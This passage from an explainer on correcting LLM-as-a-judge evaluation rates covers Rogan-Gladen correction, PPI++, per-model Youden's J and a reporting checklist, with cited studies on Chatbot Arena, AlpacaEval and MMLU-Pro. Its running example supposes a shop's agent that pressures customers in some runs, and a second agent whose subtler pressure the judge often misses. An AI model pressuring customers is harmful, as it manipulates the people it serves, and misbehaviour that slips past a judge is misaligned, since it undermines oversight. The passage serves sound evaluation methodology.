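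Suppose people label 200 of the runs at random and find 18 real cases. The 95% interval around 8.75% is then about 4.0% to 13.5%. More than half of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because most runs are clean and even a small false-positive rate adds many flags. Lee and colleagues also provide an adjusted interval for small samples and a method for choosing how many labels of each type to collect. With these error rates, the method gives a ratio of about four clean runs to every real case.

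The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and use the human labels alone. In this example, that would be more precise:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---:|
| Human labels on 200 random runs | ±3.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction, using those labels and 1,000 judged runs | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++, using the same data | ±3.0 points |

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge:

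estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all runs − judge's rate in the sample)

If people found real cases in 9% of the sample, and the judge flagged 13% of the sample but 12% of all runs, real cases were probably slightly more common in the sample than in the full set of runs. With the judge's weight λ set to 0.5, the method subtracts half of the one-point difference between the judge's two rates, which lowers the estimate from 9% to 8.5%. The method chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

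Lee and colleagues found that their correction beats human labels alone only when the judge is accurate and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity helps only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

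They still prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because PPI++ needs a labelled sample with the same true rate as the runs being measured. Reusing old labels or adding extra examples of a rare violation breaks that condition, but the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

That assumption can be hard to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments from two reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs and calculated intervals by resampling. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs, which they call plausible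 but untested.

### When the correction reverses a comparison

Comparing two agents adds another risk, because a judge may be better at spotting one agent's errors than the other's. Suppose two agents each pressure customers in 8.75% of runs, but the second does so more subtly and the judge catches only 60% of its cases. The judge flags 12% of the first agent's runs and 9.8% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the first agent's sensitivity of 0.85 gives 8.75% and 6.0%, so the second agent wrongly looks better.

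Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
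| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw error much worse and gave the wrong winner with apparent confidence. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead threefold.

Fiedler recommends checking Youden's index, J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), separately for each model being graded. This J is not the overlap score in the contract example. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge was close to useless for grading Gemma's.

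Similar values of J do not guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### What a report should publish

Fiedler proposes a checklist for judge-based results that covers the correction method, the labelled sample, the judge's error rates and the uncertainty. An evaluation that also uses rules needs a longer list:

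- the grader for each criterion, with the exact rule or prompt and the version of the judge model
- the method for combining labels, including which grader prevails in a disagreement, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results
- the count of every label for each agent, including unparseable runs and grader failures, and the joint table of action and content labels
- the number of human-labelled runs, how the evaluator selected them, and the counts of correct and incorrect labels for each agent
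- the raw and corrected rates, with an interval and a statement of which sources of uncertainty it covers
- for comparisons, the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each agent, and the difference in J with its interval
- for pairwise judging, the flip rate from the swap test

If these figures show a weak judge or unequal error rates, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. In the store-credit example, the shop could write: "The judge flagged 12% of 1,000 runs. After correcting this figure using 200 randomly chosen runs that people labelled, we estimate that the agent pressured customers in 8.75% of runs (95% interval: 4.0% to 13.5%)."
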